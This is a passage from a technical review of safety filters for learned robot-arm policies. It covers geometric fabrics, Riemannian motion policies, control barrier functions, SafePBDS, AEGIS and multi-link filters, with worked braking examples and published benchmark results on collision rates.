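Scaling $h$ with the square of speed also makes the shape of the path independent of speed. A car needs four times the sideways acceleration to take the same bend twice as fast, and $h$ grows by the same factor. *Fabrics* (Ratliff and Van Wyk, 2023) compares the result to a road network. The fabric provides the roads, and the policy chooses among them and sets the speed.

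On its own, $h$ could still speed the robot up or slow it down. The controller therefore adds an acceleration along the current direction of motion,

$$\ddot{q} = h + \alpha\dot{q},$$

and recalculates $\alpha$ in every cycle so that a chosen energy stays constant. This energy resembles kinetic energy, except that the mass may depend on the direction of travel as well as on position.

Suppose a hand has a constant mass, and near a wall its avoidance term is $4v^2$ (in metres and seconds), pointing away from the wall. If the hand's energy is constant, so is its speed, and only the part of the avoidance term at right angles to the motion remains. A hand that approaches at 45° turns parallel to the wall after getting 8.7 centimetres closer, whether it moves at 0.1 or 1 metre per second. If its path is only 10° from perpendicular to the wall, it gets 44 centimetres closer before it turns parallel.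 A hand that heads straight for the wall doesn't turn and hits it at full speed.

A designer can prevent this by making the mass grow near the wall, which slows the hand at constant energy, or by adding an ordinary push that doesn't vanish when the hand is at rest. Such a push brings back some of the old problem with targets next to obstacles. When Van Wyk and colleagues had a robot approach a wall, the fabric's performance began to degrade about 6 centimetres from it, compared with about 9 centimetres for a well-tuned RMP system.

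### How a network drives a fabric

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, use reinforcement learning to train policies for arms with many-fingered hands. They write the motion of the fabric as

$$M\ddot{q} + f + f_{\text{policy}}(a) = 0.$$

The matrix $M$ combines the weights of all the behaviours, as in an RMP tree. The force $f$ contains the hand-written terms, which are damping, speed control, and repulsion from obstacles and joint limits. Only $f_{\text{policy}}$ depends on the network's output $a$.

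That output is one number between −1 and 1 for each joint, produced 60 times a second. For the first of ADEPT's two robots, the controller multiplies each number by 0.1 radians, adds the result to the joint's current angle and clamps the sum to the joint's limits to get a target angle. A spring-like term then accelerates the joint towards the target. The term's strength levels off at a fixed maximum, and its weight is constant by default. This is the combination recommended in the previous section for making a blend predictable.

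The "current angle" is the angle of a virtual arm. The controller calculates the virtual arm's motion, and the real motors follow it. Distances to obstacles are also calculated from the virtual arm's joint angles, so if the real arm lags behind or swings wide, it can be closer to an obstacle than the fabric calculates.

*DextrAH-RGB* (Singh, Allshire et al., 2024) gives the network less freedom. The robot has 23 joints, but the policy outputs only 11 numbers. Six set a target for the palm's position and orientation, and five set a target for the fingers in a reduced space of movements derived from human grasps. The fabric determines the rest of the motion, including a default posture with the elbow out and the fingers curled.

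The choice of interface affects both safety and dexterity. In DextrAH-RGB, the arm's spare joint lets the elbow move clear of an obstacle without disturbing the palm. In ADEPT, the policy sets a target for every joint, including those that move the elbow, so the same evasive motion conflicts with the policy's command. Lee and colleagues chose full joint control because the reduced finger space limits the coordination needed to turn an object between the fingers.

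*TamedPUMA* (2025) uses a policy that learns from demonstrations instead of by trial and error. The policy is itself a second-order system, so it can supply the fabric's driving acceleration directly. The paper proposes two ways to connect the policy to the fabric. In both, the demonstrations determine where the hand goes, and the fabric handles joint limits and collisions along the whole arm.

In RMP-VICES, the policy sets the hand's motion and stiffness, while RMPs handle collisions and joint limits. Stiffness determines how hard the hand pulls towards its target. If the target is 10 centimetres inside a wall, the hand pulls towards it with 10 newtons at a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and with 100 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000. The policy therefore also controls how strongly this pull opposes the RMPs for collisions and joint limits, unless the designer limits the stiffness range.

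In RMP2, learning adjusts parts of a structured RMP controller. If it adjusts only the attraction to the target, the obstacle behaviour stays as the engineer wrote it. If it can also adjust the weights, training may weaken the obstacle behaviour when doing so increases reward, and the guard would then depend on the training data.

### Grasping, peg insertion and missing collision counts

Singh and colleagues trained their policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a real Kuka arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand. They tested it on 11 objects, each in five poses. The robot grasped and lifted the object in 44 of 55 trials (80%) with two cameras and in 41 (75%) with one. DextrAH-G, an earlier system that uses depth images, averaged 93% on the same objects.

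In a second test, the robot had to move 36 objects into a bin, one at a time. The camera-based policies succeeded with 73% to 77% of them and took 8 to 9 seconds per object, while DextrAH-G succeeded with 87% and took almost 11 seconds. Opening the window shades to let sunlight into the cameras hardly changed the success rates.

Both systems use exactly the same fabric, which is good evidence that engineers can keep one analytic controller while they replace the policy and its sensors. The published results give little evidence of how often the controller prevented a collision, because they count successful grasps and don't include a comparison with the same policy without a fabric. The robot also handled one object at a time on an otherwise clear table, so it had few obstacles to avoid besides the table and itself.

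Singh and colleagues report that the fabric's table avoidance can make small objects hard to grasp, because the fingers have to get close to the table. They would prefer the policy to learn table avoidance from its sensors. That might improve grasping, but it would also move the table constraint out of the guard and into the network that the guard is meant to limit.

ADEPT's tasks involve more contact. The robot has to pick up a peg, turn it in its hand and push it into a matching hole, or stand a plate in a dish rack. Lee and colleagues ran ten trials of each task on real robots, the Kuka with the Allegro hand and a Flexiv arm with a five-fingered Sharpa hand.

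| Robot and task | Sensors | Reached the object | Lifted it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuka, star-shaped peg | cameras | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Kuka, square-and-round peg | cameras | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Kuka, plate | cameras | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Flexiv, square-and-round peg | cameras | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Flexiv, square-and-round peg | cameras and touch | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The robots reached the object in all 50 trials and completed the task in 25. Lee and colleagues attribute many of the failures to perception and unstable grasps. These results measure skill and don't show how many collisions the fabric prevented, because a robot can fail safely, for example by dropping the peg, or succeed even though a finger scrapes the table.

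ADEPT's ablations change the training recipe but keep the fabric. Removing the fabric would be harder than switching off ATACOM, which Tölle and colleagues added to an already trained π0. ADEPT's policies learn by acting through the fabric, over the equivalent of 57 years of simulated robot time for the Kuka and 228 for the Flexiv. They also take the virtual arm's position, velocity and acceleration as inputs. Without the fabric, the network would have to control the robot directly, which it never did in training, so a fair comparison would need a second policy trained without the fabric.

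Lee and colleagues also adjust the fabric's damping and speed limit during training as the policy improves, which they describe as gradually relaxing the fabric's influence. (The damping rises from 10 to 20 in one appendix but falls in another.) An engineer has to check the final settings to know what protects the deployed robot.

ADEPT's collision geometry also leaves out held objects. ADEPT covers the arm, palm and fingers with 31 imaginary spheres and keeps these away from listed obstacles and from each other. A plate in the hand extends well beyond the spheres, so it can hit a shelf even when the fabric keeps every finger clear.

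Ratliff and Van Wyk developed much of the theory of fabrics and also co-wrote the DextrAH-RGB and ADEPT papers. If an independent group counted contacts with and without the fabric, the results would be much stronger evidence for its safety than either system's success rates.

### The dispute over guarantees

Lee and colleagues write that the fabric keeps its safety and stability guarantees when the policy controls all the joints. The SafePBDS paper, which presents a related controller with added hard constraints, objects that this family of methods encodes safety in the behaviour without enforcing it as a hard constraint. The answer depends on which theorem applies when the input comes from a network.

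The convergence theorem of Xie and colleagues assumes, like the RMPflow theorem, that the input is the slope of a potential plus damping. This covers a fixed target, but in ADEPT the controller sets each new target relative to the virtual arm's latest position. If the network keeps outputting 1 for a joint, the target stays 0.1 radians ahead of the joint's position until the joint nears its limit. The theorem covers each target separately, but not a sequence of targets that the network keeps moving.

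Ratliff and Van Wyk prove a result for any finite policy. Let $a_\pi$ be the acceleration that the policy adds and $M_E$ the mass matrix of the fabric's energy $E$. Since the fabric itself conserves energy, only the policy can change it:

$$E(T) = E(0) + \int_0^T \dot{q}^TM_E\,a_\pi\,dt.$$

The energy is therefore finite after any finite time. If the controller then replaces the policy's input with damping, the robot comes to rest.

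This guarantee holds for arbitrary networks, but it doesn't cover avoiding obstacles. It holds even when a policy drives the hand over the barrier around an obstacle, as in the previous section's example, because the hand's energy is still finite. The robot also needs room to stop. With damping of 10 per second, a hand moving at 1 metre per second coasts another 10 centimetres after the policy's input stops.

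If the damping acts only along the direction of motion, the coasting robot slows down without leaving the fabric's path, so it still follows any bend around an obstacle as it stops. An ordinary brake that slows each joint separately could pull the hand off the path.

While the policy is active, though, it can push the robot from one path to another. Ratliff and Van Wyk show that any policy's input splits into a part that changes the speed and a part that steers, but this result does not prevent the steering part from pointing at a wall. They also prove that if the robot comes to rest under a bounded policy, it does so where the policy's input is zero. The fabric therefore doesn't displace the goal, but the theorem gives no protection if the network's goal is inside an obstacle.

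As with RMPs, a weight that grows without limit and fast enough as the hand nears an obstacle could still keep the hand away from it under any bounded input, at least in an ideal model. But Ratliff and Van Wyk consider unbounded accelerations and weights impractical for real robots. Their 2023 paper covers only the case without constraints, and they note that practical systems often use softer terms to avoid obstacles.

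ADEPT uses such softer terms. It sets a minimum for the distance in its obstacle weight, so the weight stays finite at contact. It also caps the joint-limit weights and the total weight of all the collision spheres. The cap on the total can matter when several parts of the robot are in tight places at once.

Suppose the budget is 10, the fabric pushes a fingertip away from a table at 4 m/s², and the policy pulls it towards the table at 5 m/s² with weight 1. If only the fingertip is near an obstacle, it gets the whole budget and accelerates away from the table at 3.2 m/s². If nine other spheres of the same size are just as close to other surfaces, the fingertip's share falls to 1, and it accelerates towards the table at 0.5 m/s². Because the fabric's and the policy's influence are both limited, an engineer could calculate the worst case for a particular robot and choose the budget accordingly.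 Lee and colleagues do not report such a calculation.

The limit on acceleration creates a similar gap. After adding up all the forces, ADEPT scales the result down to protect the hardware. The first two arm joints may accelerate or brake at no more than 7.5 radians per second squared. The speed control adds strong damping when the energy of the arm joints and the palm exceeds 1. For an arm turning about its first joint with the palm 70 centimetres from the axis, an energy of 1 corresponds to a palm speed of about 1.1 metres per second. From that speed, the palm needs about 11 centimetres to stop at the maximum braking rate. If the repulsion becomes strong only at a shorter distance, the arm may not stop in time even if the fabric commands the right direction.

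ADEPT's stability claim has reasonable support, because the policy's pull has a maximum, damping is always on, and extra damping limits the speed. SafePBDS's safety objection is right about this version of the fabric, because its obstacle avoidance is a soft constraint with finite strength. The objection doesn't apply to every possible fabric, though. Ratliff and Van Wyk point out that the 2021 theory can include hard constraints, whose forces then act as part of the input that drives the fabric.

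Some of the disagreement comes from the word "safe". Lee and colleagues cite *Geometric Fabrics: a Safe Guiding Medium for Policy Learning* (Van Wyk et al., 2024) for the fabric's guarantees. In that paper, a robot hand turns a cube between its fingers, and according to the abstract, even policy actions that jump between extremes are safe for real robots. A fabric can smooth such jumps because the policy changes the acceleration, not the position. With ADEPT's limit of 22.5 radians per second squared for a finger joint, one policy step can change the joint's speed by at most 0.375 radians per second. This protects gears and motors from violent commands, but the robot can still hit the table while moving smoothly.

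The disagreement also reflects a design choice. Van Wyk and colleagues criticize null-space rankings as too strict and say it is unclear whether reaching a target or avoiding obstacles should take priority overall. A continuously shifting balance is sensible for generating fluent motion. But a guard behind an unpredictable network has a narrower job, in which avoiding obstacles clearly takes priority.

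### Changing the goal instead of the command

*Deep Reactive Policy* (2025) runs the analytic part, an RMP, before the network. The network is a learned motion planner that moves an arm towards a set of goal joint angles. The RMP uses a point cloud, a set of measured points on the surfaces around the robot, to detect approaching obstacles. It moves the joint goal away from these obstacles, and the network then acts on the altered goal.

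In this arrangement, the network still receives a joint goal, as it did in training, so it can use what it learned about getting around obstacles. Correcting the network's output might instead move the arm into a position from which the network was never trained to continue.

The drawback is that the formula no longer limits what the robot does. Suppose a joint's goal is 1 radian and a person reaches in from that side, so the RMP moves the goal to 0.7. If the network follows the new goal, the joint stops short of the person. But no later step corrects the network if it misinterprets an unfamiliar scene and commands 1.2. Even when the network follows the new goal, the arm could hit the person on its way to 0.7, because a safe goal doesn't guarantee a safe path.

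None of the theorems above applies to such a system as a whole, because they describe a robot whose motion follows the analytic equation, and here the motion follows the network. The RMP isn't strictly a guard, because it never changes or refuses the network's command. It can make collisions less frequent, and tests with and without it can measure by how much, but the results hold only for scenes like those tested. Limiting the command would require a filter between the network and the motors.

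## Barrier constraints as hard limits on the command

Control barrier functions filter the network's commands before they reach the motors. The designer writes each safety limit as an inequality that the command must satisfy in every control cycle. A large enough command from the policy can outweigh a soft constraint, but not an inequality. Safety therefore depends on whether some command satisfies all the inequalities and whether the robot can execute it.

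### The barrier condition

As before, $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a hand near an obstacle, $h$ can be the distance between them minus a required clearance. Nagumo's test only asks that $h$ doesn't decrease at the edge, so a filter that applied it literally would brake as abruptly as the set-based tasks. A control barrier function also limits the motion inside the set:

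$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge the condition is the same as Nagumo's.

If $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ for some positive constant $\gamma$, the proof of forward invariance takes one line. Multiplying $h$ by $e^{\gamma t}$ and differentiating gives

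$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{\gamma t}\right) = (\dot{h} + \gamma h)\,e^{\gamma t} \geq 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(t) \geq h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

If $h$ starts positive, the barrier inequality keeps it positive. If the robot starts outside the safe set, $h$ is negative and the same inequality forces it to rise, so the violation shrinks exponentially. ATACOM needs a separate error term for this recovery.

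### The closest permitted command

The policy's command enters the condition through $\dot{h}$. For a velocity-controlled arm among fixed obstacles, $\dot{h} = J_h\dot{q}$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$. Each limit is therefore a linear inequality in the joint velocities, and the filter can find the permitted command closest to the policy's with a quadratic program:

$$\text{minimize } \|\dot{q} - \dot{q}_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{h,i}\,\dot{q} \geq -\alpha(h_i) \text{ for every limit } i.$$

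With a single limit, the solution is

$$\dot{q} = \dot{q}_{\text{policy}} + J_h^+\max\big(0,\; -\alpha(h) - J_h\dot{q}_{\text{policy}}\big).$$

At $h = 0$ this constraint is the same as the rule for set-based tasks from the null-space section. The barrier version takes effect before $h$ reaches 0 and tightens gradually as $h$ shrinks. When the tip of the three-link arm is 5 centimetres above the table and $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the tip may fall at no more than 0.1 metres per second. The policy's command of $(-0.3, 0, 0)$ would make it fall at 0.6, so the program changes the command to $(-0.133, 0.083, 0.083)$, and the tip falls at exactly 0.1.

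Unlike ATACOM, the barrier program does not change a command that already satisfies the inequalities. But it may have no solution when several limits conflict.

### Keeping a hand 5 centimetres away

Suppose a hand must stay at least 0.05 metres from an obstacle at distance $d$, so $h = d - 0.05$, and the designer chooses $\alpha(h) = 2h$. The policy keeps commanding a speed of 0.4 metres per second straight toward the obstacle.

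| Distance | $h$ | Fastest permitted approach | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The command passes unchanged until the hand is 0.25 metres away. From there the filter cuts it more and more.

The proof assumes that the robot moves at the filtered speed. A hand that follows the limit has speed $v = 2h$, so it must brake at $2v$. If it is moving at the full 0.5 m/s when it is 0.30 m away, it must brake at 1 m/s². A robot that can brake at only 0.8 m/s² exceeds the limit immediately, and the guarantee no longer applies.

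In this case the robot still happens to have enough room to stop. Braking at 0.8 m/s², it needs 16 centimetres and has 25. But the permitted speed grows in proportion to the distance, while the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 0.55 metres from the obstacle, the filter permits 1 metre per second. The robot would then need 62.5 centimetres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 0.35 metres per second.

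A cap on the approach speed restores the guarantee. Following the limit requires braking at $\gamma v$, so with $\gamma = 2$ and 0.8 m/s² of available braking, the cap is 0.4 m/s. The designer can also derive $\alpha$ from the available braking. With $\alpha(h) = \sqrt{2ah}$, the limit is the speed from which constant braking at $a$ stops the hand at the minimum distance. For $a = 0.8$ m/s², this permits 0.63 m/s at 0.30 m and 0.28 m/s at 0.10 m. Both speeds are higher than the linear rule allows, but this limit uses all the available braking and leaves no reserve for delay.

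### Acceleration and torque commands

If the robot takes accelerations, the condition $\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h)$ can't constrain the command directly. The rate $\dot{h}$ depends on the current velocity, which the robot already has, and the command affects only how that velocity will change. Control engineers say that such a limit has *relative degree* two, because $h$ has to be differentiated twice before the command appears. The remedy is to treat the speed limit itself as a second barrier,

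$$h_2 = \dot{h} + \alpha(h), \qquad \dot{h}_2 \geq -\alpha_2(h_2).$$

With $\alpha(h) = \gamma_1h$ and $\alpha_2(h_2) = \gamma_2h_2$, this becomes

$$\ddot{h} \geq -(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,\dot{h} - \gamma_1\gamma_2h.$$

Because $\ddot{h} = J_h\ddot{q} + \dot{J}_h\dot{q}$, the inequality is linear in the joint accelerations. The first Riemannian motion policies left out the term $\dot{J}_h\dot{q}$. For a torque-controlled arm, the filter also needs an accurate mass matrix, as null-space projection with torques does.

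With both constants equal to 2, the hand in the example must brake at $4v - 4h$ or more. At 0.4 m/s, this filter starts to act 0.45 metres from the obstacle instead of 0.25, and the braking peaks at about 0.3 m/s² instead of 0.8. The proof also requires $h_2 \geq 0$ at the start, so it doesn't cover a hand that is already approaching faster than $2h$ when the filter switches on.

Morton and Pavone list which limits need which form:

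| Limit on | Velocity control | Torque control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint or hand position, collisions, singular postures | first-order barrier | second-order barrier |
| Joint or hand velocity | plain inequality | first-order barrier |
| Joint torque | does not apply | plain inequality |

Torque limits can make the program unsolvable. In the example, the barrier requires the robot to brake at 1 m/s² or more, but its motors allow at most 0.8 m/s². Morton and Pavone relax the barrier with a heavily penalized slack variable so that the program always returns a command. They say the relaxed program enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it. A program with added speed or torque limits also doesn't guarantee forward invariance unless the barrier accounts for those limits, though they note that it often still works in practice. The speed cap above is a simple way to build the limits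 into the barrier.

Filters for velocity-controlled robots have a related weakness, because they assume that the low-level controller tracks the filtered velocity. Morton and Pavone simulated a robot commanded to move its hand rapidly back and forth along a straight line that extended outside the permitted region. A velocity filter and a torque filter both kept the hand inside the region, but the velocity filter commanded speeds that the motors could not reach, and the hand strayed from the line. Morton and Pavone recommend torque control for fast motion and advise against fast motion if only velocity control is available.

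### Sampling, delay and moving obstacles

The proof also assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but in practice the robot holds each command until the next update. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ and a time $T$ between updates, a hand that moves straight at a fixed obstacle uses up a fraction $\gamma T$ of the remaining $h$ in each step, so it can't cross the limit as long as $\gamma T \leq 1$. Two updates a second would be enough for $\gamma = 2$, but the filter needs at least ten for $\gamma = 10$, the value used in the experiments of Morton and Pavone and of *VLSA*.

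Old measurements are more dangerous than slow updates. Suppose $\gamma = 10$, the hand approaches at 0.4 metres per second, and each distance measurement reaches the filter 0.1 seconds late. The filter should start to slow the hand when $h$ is 4 centimetres, but by the time that measurement arrives, the hand is already at the limit. The hand travels another 2 centimetres while the filter is still responding to old measurements, so it comes within 3 centimetres of the obstacle instead of stopping at the 5-centimetre minimum. With $\gamma = 2$ and the same delay, the hand would stay outside the minimum distance because the filter would start to slow it much earlier.

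A larger $\gamma$ also requires stronger braking, 4 m/s² in this example. Morton and Pavone suggest starting with $\gamma = 1$ and raising it until the robot nearly reaches its speed or torque limits in fast motions. That is sensible for a simulation with perfect measurements, but on a real robot the delay may limit $\gamma$ to a smaller value than the motors do.

If the obstacle moves towards the hand at speed $w$, the hand has to retreat at $w - \alpha(h)$ or faster. For example, an obstacle might approach at 0.8 metres per second while the arm can retreat at 0.5 at most, with $\alpha(h) = 2h$ again. At a distance of 0.30 metres, the hand must retreat at 0.3 metres per second. At 0.20 metres, it must retreat at full speed. Any closer, no command within the arm's speed limit satisfies the constraint, and the obstacle gains on the hand at 0.3 metres per second. It breaches the minimum distance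 half a second later and reaches the hand a sixth of a second after that. No choice of $\alpha$ prevents this if the obstacle keeps coming and the arm can only move straight back. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, acknowledge that their own filter has the same limit. They also acknowledge a second limit, which is that the faster an obstacle moves, the further it is from its position on the filter's latest map.

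Some filters track an obstacle's position but omit its velocity from the inequality. The hand then starts to retreat only once the obstacle is too close, and the violation settles at $w/\gamma$, where $w$ is the obstacle's speed. For $\gamma = 10$, the violation is 5 millimetres for an obstacle drifting at 5 centimetres per second and 10 centimetres for a person's arm swinging at 1 metre per second. A fixed safety margin can absorb the smaller violation but hardly the larger one.

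### Operational space control barrier functions

The program above measures closeness in joint velocity. On the two-link arm of the first section, that choice made the hand slide along the table three times as fast as the policy intended. Measuring closeness only at the hand avoids this, but on an arm with spare joints, the filter may then move the elbow for no reason. Morton and Pavone keep the ranking from null-space control, with the pose of the hand first and the arm's posture second, and measure changes in both:

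$$\|W_oJ(\dot{q} - \dot{q}_{\text{nom}})\|^2 + \|W_jN(\dot{q} - \dot{q}_{\text{nom}})\|^2.$$

Here $\dot{q}_{\text{nom}}$ is the command from the ranked controller, $J$ is the Jacobian of the hand and $N$ is its null-space projector. The first term is the change in the hand's motion, and the second is the change in the motion that leaves the hand still. When a barrier forces a change, the weight matrices $W_o$ and $W_j$ determine how far the hand and the posture each depart from $\dot{q}_{\text{nom}}$. The ranking between them is then soft, but the barriers remain hard constraints on both.

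A barrier that isn't close to its limit takes up none of the arm's degrees of freedom, as in a hierarchical quadratic program, so a seven-joint arm can have 168 barriers. In one simulation, an operator drove the hand towards the limit of each of these conditions, and the arm violated none of them. One condition kept the arm away from singular postures by requiring a standard measure of how freely the hand can move to stay above a threshold.

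With all 168 conditions, the torque version of the program ran at about 1,900 updates a second on a small desktop computer, even when it included the forces that arise in rapid motion. In another simulation, the arm's 21 collision spheres had to avoid a table and 50 randomly placed spheres. This required more than 1,000 conditions, and the velocity version still ran well above 100 updates a second. Morton and Pavone did not test the method on a real arm or with a learned policy, although they designed it with learned policies in mind.

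### SafePBDS

Barriers can also be added to a blend of behaviours, as in SafePBDS, the method presented in *Safe and Steerable Geometric Motion Policies for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (Wu, Bonalli and colleagues, 2026). SafePBDS builds on pullback bundle dynamical systems, which, like the related Riemannian motion policies, combine desired accelerations from many task spaces in a weighted average. In that earlier method, safety was one of the behaviours being averaged, so the others could outweigh it. SafePBDS still averages the task behaviours but enforces safety through constraints.

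A designer writes each safety function in whatever task space suits it, such as the distance from one link to an obstacle. The controller pulls each second-order barrier condition back through the Jacobian to get a linear inequality on the joint accelerations. In each cycle, it solves two quadratic programs under these inequalities. The first finds the best acceleration for the built-in behaviours, and the second adds an input from a planner or learned policy. If the input is zero, the built-in behaviour continues unchanged.

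Wu and colleagues claim that safety holds under any such input. This is because the input appears only in the cost that the program minimizes, not in the constraints. In the earlier section on Riemannian motion policies, a faulty command of 100 m/s² drove the robot into an obstacle even though avoiding the obstacle had ten times the weight. Here the same command would change which of the permitted accelerations the robot follows, but it couldn't permit any new ones.

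The claim requires the robot to start slowly enough, as with any second-order barrier, and to have a motor for every joint. The Jacobian of each safety task must also have full rank, which rules out singular postures for that task. The proofs assume that the joints can accelerate as hard as necessary, so they don't cover the robot in the braking example. They show that a permitted acceleration exists for each safety function separately, but a robot near several limits at once needs one acceleration that satisfies them all. Wu and colleagues also rely on a separate low-level controller to produce the commanded accelerations.

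They tested safety in simulation. In one test, a point moving on a sphere stayed out of a forbidden region while an input pushed it continuously towards the region's centre, ten times as strongly as the inputs they used for ordinary steering. In another, a seven-joint arm had to turn its hand to 50 random orientations, each with a ball of 8 centimetres radius placed at random nearby. The arm kept the required clearance in all 50 runs with the barriers, but violated it in 11 when the obstacle barriers were removed. It reached the goal orientation every time in both versions. With no violations in 50 runs, the violation rate for scenes like these is below about 6% at 95% confidence.

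In the paper's best-known result, a real Franka arm with a four-fingered hand successfully grasped household objects in 111 of 120 trials. This task success rate doesn't measure how many trials were free of violations, since a grasp can fail without a collision or succeed even if a clearance is violated. Most of the 84 barriers in the grasping controller concern joint limits and clearances, and a few concern whether the fingertips hold the object firmly from enough sides. The inputs came from hand-written routines. Wu and colleagues leave combining SafePBDS with reinforcement learning or a vision-language-action model to future work, so its guarantee under arbitrary inputs has not been tested with inputs from learned policies, which matter most for a guard.

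### AEGIS

Hu, Liu and colleagues present AEGIS in *VLSA*. It filters the output of π0.5, a vision-language-action model and successor to π0, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. At the start of an episode, a separate model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and cameras supply its position and shape. AEGIS encloses this obstacle in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another.

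The function $h$ measures the gap between the two ellipsoids as the distance from a plane touching the hand's ellipsoid to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If $h$ is positive, the plane separates the two. The filter keeps rotating the plane to find a wide gap, because a badly placed plane would make the hand seem closer to the obstacle than it is. With one obstacle, the filter has only one inequality to solve, which takes about a third of a millisecond.

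To test it, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to 16 existing tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle across the path, and each version runs 50 times with different object positions, for 1,600 episodes in all. The baselines were π0.5 without the filter and OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model. π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and completed the task in 57.8%. With AEGIS, it avoided collisions in 68.9% and completed the task in 67.5%. OpenVLA-OFT did much worse than either. (Its printed average of 5.7% for collision avoidance doesn't match its results on the four groups of tasks, which average 11.3%, but the ranking is the same.)

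Two other groups have since run AEGIS on the same benchmark, which makes its figures unusually well supported for this field.

| Tests by | π0.5 alone: collision-free / completed | π0.5 with AEGIS: collision-free / completed |
|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | 17.1% / 57.8% | 68.9% / 67.5% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | 16.6% / 60.0% | 69.3% / 64.9% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% / 49.1% | 73.0% / 68.1% |

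The three set-ups differed. Wilkinson and colleagues, for instance, gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle, ran it at 100 updates a second instead of 20 and judged collisions by different criteria. Even so, AEGIS prevented most collisions in all three, though a collision still occurred in more than a quarter of episodes.

These collisions are consistent with the theorem in *VLSA*, which guarantees that the hand won't hit the obstacle if the system has found the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to obstacles that the system identified, located or sized incorrectly. They add that links other than the hand may collide because the filter doesn't constrain them. They also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, in two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each, but show the results only on video and give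 no counts.

### Beyond the hand

Agarwal and Raghunathan extend AEGIS to more of the arm in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. Their filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and adds one inequality per ellipsoid to the same program. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded. The filter also tracks the obstacle with a camera and moves the obstacle's ellipsoid to match.

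They compared it with π0.5 alone, AEGIS and operational space control barrier functions (OSCBF). Besides the standard SafeLIBERO scenes, they created six conditions in which the obstacle either stood still or moved at up to 5 centimetres per second, circling, going back and forth or moving away. An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle shifts by more than about a millimetre from where it should be.

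| Filter | Moving-obstacle benchmark: collision / completed | Static SafeLIBERO: collision / completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% / 62.9% | 83.4% / 60.0% |
| OSCBF | 49.0% / 65.2% | 66.9% / 60.6% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% / 62.6% | 30.8% / 64.9% |
| Multi-link | 27.3% / 61.4% | 27.0% / 60.3% |

On the moving-obstacle benchmark, the robot collided significantly less often with the multi-link filter than with AEGIS. It also completed more episodes without a collision, 50.4% against 44.9%, but that difference wasn't significant. The collision criterion is strict, and counting only episodes with recorded contact between robot and obstacle lowers the collision rates to 53.9% without a filter, 31.9% with OSCBF, 23.6% with AEGIS and 13.2% with the multi-link filter.

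The poor result for OSCBF is weak evidence against its control law, because its published collision spheres stop short of the open fingertips and left part of the gripper unprotected. In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest away, Agarwal and Raghunathan gave OSCBF a larger obstacle model, a sphere around the whole object. Its collision rate was then 25.8%, not significantly different from the multi-link filter's 22.4%. How completely the collision shapes cover the robot and the obstacle seems to matter more here than the choice of barrier program.

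A cleaner comparison changes only which parts of the arm the filter protects. On static SafeLIBERO, collisions occurred in 31.3% of episodes when the filter guarded only the hand, and in 25.2% when it also guarded the wrist and forearm. When the filter had the obstacle's exact position and shape from the simulator, the rates were 21.9% and 14.4%. Guarding the wrist and forearm therefore prevents a meaningful share of the collisions, but not all of them, even with perfect knowledge of the obstacle.

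Several gaps in the filter could explain the remaining collisions. It predicts the forearm's motion from the commanded motion of the hand, but the simulated arm has a spare joint and may move its forearm differently. The inequality has no term for obstacle velocity. Most seriously, if the program has no solution, the filter sends the policy's original command to the robot. A guard should withhold that command, because the program is most likely to fail when the arm has little room to move, which is also when the unfiltered command is most dangerous. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge these gaps and present the reduction in collisions as an empirical result rather than a guarantee.

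The filter was also tested on a small real arm, an SO-101, in four tasks that involved placing an object with a bottle or box in the way. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter made no difference and the episodes were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. However, a person moved the obstacle by hand, so conditions weren't identical. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without.

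None of these ellipsoids follows the shape of an object in the hand, so a robot that carries a long box past a bottle can knock the bottle over even if its gripper stays clear. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the held object as an extension of the last link. Their filter, VLPSA, places hundreds of sample points over the whole arm and gives each its own inequality. To protect the surface between the points, it enlarges every obstacle by the point spacing. When the robot grasps something, the filter adds points around the object.

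VLPSA also computes $h$ differently, by dividing the workspace into small cells, marking those that contain an obstacle, and solving Poisson's equation over the free space with $h = 0$ on every obstacle surface. This gives one smooth function for the whole scene, however irregular the obstacles, so the filter doesn't have to pick a single obstacle or approximate it as an ellipsoid.

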